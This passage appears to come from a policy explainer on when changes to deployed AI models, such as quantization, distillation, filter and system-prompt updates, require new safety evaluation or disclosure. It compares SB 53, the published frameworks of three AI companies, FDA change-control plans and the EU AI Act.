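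- **4-bit conversion:** If a large developer compresses its own frontier model, its published criteria determine whether a new report is due. A host that only compresses someone else's model has not trained a frontier model, so the duty does not reach it.
- **Distilled student:** A small student whose total training stays below 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, even if its teacher is.
- **System prompt:** The developer could argue that the model itself has not changed, although the version that customers use behaves differently.

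The law mainly addresses *catastrophic risk*, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore reasonably leave an ordinary rise in over-refusal out of its criteria.

### What triggers a new evaluation at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

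| Framework | What triggers a new evaluation | Compressed or updated versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (versions from October 2024 to 2025) | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods | Updates count through these limits |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or new deployment conditions that make an earlier report inapplicable | Incremental updates and distilled models, if their capabilities rise unexpectedly |
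| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) | The first external release of a new frontier model | Later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

Effective compute measures training in a way that also counts improvements in methods. In February 2026, Anthropic reorganized its policy around risk reports every three to six months, with further analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Regular reports can cover a series of small updates that each fall below a threshold.

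Of the three frameworks, only OpenAI's lists distilled models among its triggers for a new evaluation, and none lists quantization. Most of the triggers are based on increased capability, whereas quantization tends to leave capability the same or reduce it. A 4-bit version could therefore stop refusing harmful requests without requiring a new evaluation. OpenAI's rule on deployment conditions might apply to a weakened filter if the earlier report relied on it.

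The companies often test more than these triggers require. OpenAI, for example, published safety scores for its 2026 updates to GPT-5.5 Instant. But a customer can't infer from a framework alone that the provider reran its refusal tests after a particular update.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have a working alternative to deciding after each change whether it was large enough to matter. In 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure. FDA guidance from December 2024 asks for three parts:

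1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass, and how the manufacturer will release it and inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a reserved test set and does no worse for any age group. If a retrained version finds 96% and meets the age-group condition, the manufacturer can release it. If it finds 93%, the old version stays in use. Detecting tumours would be a new purpose outside the plan, so the manufacturer would have to apply to the FDA again.

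A plan for a language model could similarly allow a switch to a 4-bit build if attack success and over-refusal stay within agreed margins in every language the product supports, and allow changes to the system prompt after a shorter test. The size of the computation would not matter, because the plan would require direct tests of behaviour. The EU AI Act already has a similar exception in Article 43. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider set out in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

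Such plans are easier to write for a stroke detector, which has one task and a correct answer for each scan. A general chatbot has many more uses, and its test prompts can leak into training data. Even a well-designed plan can miss effects on other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to determine when to raise an alarm on the ward. An approved update makes the first program more accurate but changes what its scores mean, so the alarms may get worse even though the second program hasn't changed. An operator that passes a language model's output to other software would need to test the whole chain.

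### Should providers have to disclose every change?

A duty to disclose every change could make users less safe if it delayed urgent fixes. Suppose a provider discovers a new jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon. The provider could block the attack with a filter within an hour, but if it had to finish a full evaluation and publish a report first, attackers could keep using the jailbreak in the meantime. Attackers could also learn from a detailed notice which topics the filter covers and what to try next. Providers change their systems so often that readers might miss the few important notices among many trivial ones.

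Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist firm triggers because these would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they do not claim that AI carries the same risks. They also note that the EU's compute threshold leaves out many changes to deployed systems, such as new filters and routing.

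If a provider doesn't disclose changes to its system, an audit can become outdated soon after it ends. For example, an auditor might find in March that a chatbot resists jailbreaks, and the provider might replace the chatbot's filter in April. A hospital that reads the audit in May would have no way to know that the tested version is no longer available.

Most of the conflict is about when providers disclose a change and how much detail they give. A provider could make an urgent fix at once and log it within a few days, as under Abraham and Bucknall's proposed trigger for component changes. The public entry could give the date, the affected model names and the kind of component, without revealing the filter's rules. This would let auditors know to repeat the test while giving attackers little information. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity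 or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.
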